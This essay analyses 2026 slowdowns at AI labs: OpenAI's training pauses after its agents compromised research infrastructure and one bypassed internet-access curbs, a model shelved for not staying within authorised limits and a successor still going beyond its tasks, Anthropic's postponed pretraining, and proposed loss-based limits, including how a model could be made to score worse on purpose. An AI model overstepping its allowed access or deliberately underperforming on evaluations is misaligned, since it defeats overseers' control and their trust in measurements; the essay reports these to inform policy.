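On 20 July 2026, OpenAI discovered that its own AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, the company shut down the service that runs programs during training and restored it with restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. OpenAI said in its newsletter that it wanted to speed up work on safeguards, including monitoring for concerning behaviour and stronger security where it develops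 models. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed paused for longer, while smaller training runs and tests continued. The large run restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026).

On 7 August, early evidence suggested that Astra might have "critical" cyber capabilities under OpenAI's safety rules, and the company moved the model to more secure computers. The Next Web reports that in the following week, the number of GPUs assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the number assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop. These percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the GPUs in the workloads OpenAI analysed, and that total use fell by only about 2%. A pause like this delays one model but may let others finish sooner.

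OpenAI still released Astra on 3 September. Later that month, the company again paused training of its most capable models after an agent in a training run got around limits on its internet access, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. On 28 September, Reuters cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for public release in October, because it did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

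GPT-6.1 Astra was a finished or nearly finished model, and the reported objection was to its behaviour, not its ability. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so customers waited perhaps a month or two longer for a new Astra. The release doesn't prove that OpenAI had solved the problem, since Zvi found that 6.2 still tended to go beyond the task it was given and called it "pretty misaligned".

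### Anthropic's postponed training run

In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up. In a sequel published on 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he disclosed that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, as Rojas reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (2026). He wrote that the company wanted to protect the model's parameters better against theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it follows the intentions and rules its developers set. He also wrote that no particular incident had prompted the decision.

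Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical employees from pretraining, reinforcement learning and serving to safety and security projects, having already moved dozens. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, by Mathur, adds that the company has set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Smaller-scale research continues, and Amodei expects it to make up for "some (but far from all)" of the delay. If the safety work has not gone far enough by January, Anthropic will wait longer.

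Anthropic's customers would hardly have noticed a delay, because the company had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. However, it was also holding back the general release of some newer models until it could detect misuse better.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical newsletter article, questions Anthropic's motive for the delay. No outsider saw the original November date, and Anthropic alone decides when its precautions are good enough. The company listed its shares on 19 November, eleven days before the essay. In its prospectus, filed on 26 October, it had already told investors that it had recently decided to delay pretraining a new model "for more than a month" to guard against theft. According to the article, Anthropic first disclosed the delay to investors as a risk and then presented it to the public as leadership on safety. Zvi mentions another line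 of the prospectus, which says Amodei's call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines".

These facts are better evidence about Anthropic's publicity than about the delay itself. Anthropic probably did move the date, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, as Tech Trenches acknowledges. The filing also came before November, so the company didn't invent a safety reason after a failed start that month. Anthropic could still have had other reasons to wait, such as chips or data that weren't ready, and the essay would read the same.

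Independent evaluators might be able to check whether a delay was made for safety. Exame (2026) reports that Anthropic gave six METR staff access to internal systems comparable to what its own risk teams have, with exceptions including some details of model design. Anthropic has no general veto over METR's published findings, but it can require METR to remove certain confidential material.

### What a gap between releases can show

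Release dates show how long the public waited for a model, but not whether the delay was for safety work or better hardware. Tech Trenches reports that Amodei said in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. Without that statement, an outsider could have attributed the four-month delay to a training run that went wrong.

A short pause would not show up in the capability trend either. The index rises 14 points a year, so six weeks of progress adds 1.6 points, while Epoch AI's uncertainty range for Gemini 3 Pro alone spans almost 7. Anthropic's delay will affect releases in 2027 at the earliest, and by then the transfer of so many engineers may have slowed the model by more than six weeks.

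The causes of a delay can also overlap. A restricted cluster protects a model from theft, but engineers have to build it and get it working. If the cluster is late, the company could truthfully blame either security or hardware. A company disappointed by its model also has a strong incentive to mention safety first.

The accounts of Orion's delay are less ambiguous. Employees complained of weak results, narrow data and slow training, and none of the reported explanations was a pause for safety. Before outsiders can blame a technical limit for the delay of a model in 2026, they need to know when its training started and ended and how its loss compared with the forecast.

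### Limits based on loss

Pachocki had written in September that he expected and hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common. When he published OpenAI's loss figures in November, he proposed that developers agree not to train past a certain loss until they reached a specified milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. His example is a successor to the present method of reading the reasoning steps a model writes down. PYMNTS notes that he set no first limit or date, and The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) found no report of another developer agreeing to the plan.

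According to Free Press Journal, he considers the matter urgent because simple ideas in AI research have often gone unnoticed for years. He thinks AI systems could find many of them at once, leading to a rapid series of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. A limit on compute would not stop such advances, because a better method reaches the same loss with fewer operations, but a limit on loss would apply whatever method the developer used.

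Measuring loss fairly is harder. Davidmanheim points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026) that Anthropic splits text into many more tokens than OpenAI does, which lowers the average loss per token. For example, a loss of 0.84 per token would fall to 0.70 if the tokenizer used 20% more tokens for the same text. Anthropic would then reach a shared limit with a weaker model.

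A developer could also cheat by making a capable model score worse on the test. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support a limit but prefer other ways of slowing development. They observe that a model could be extremely capable without ever using the letter Z. If it gave every token containing a Z a probability of one in a billion, and such tokens made up 1% of the test, its loss would rise by 0.21. A model with a loss of 0.70, the level at which Pachocki expects new abilities to appear, would then score 0.91, the same as GPT-4.

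Even a limit adopted in good faith might not slow products much, because developers could put more work into post-training, as OpenAI did before 2026. But outsiders would have another reason to be careful about what they infer from release dates, since a developer could hold back a large new model because pretraining had made it too capable.
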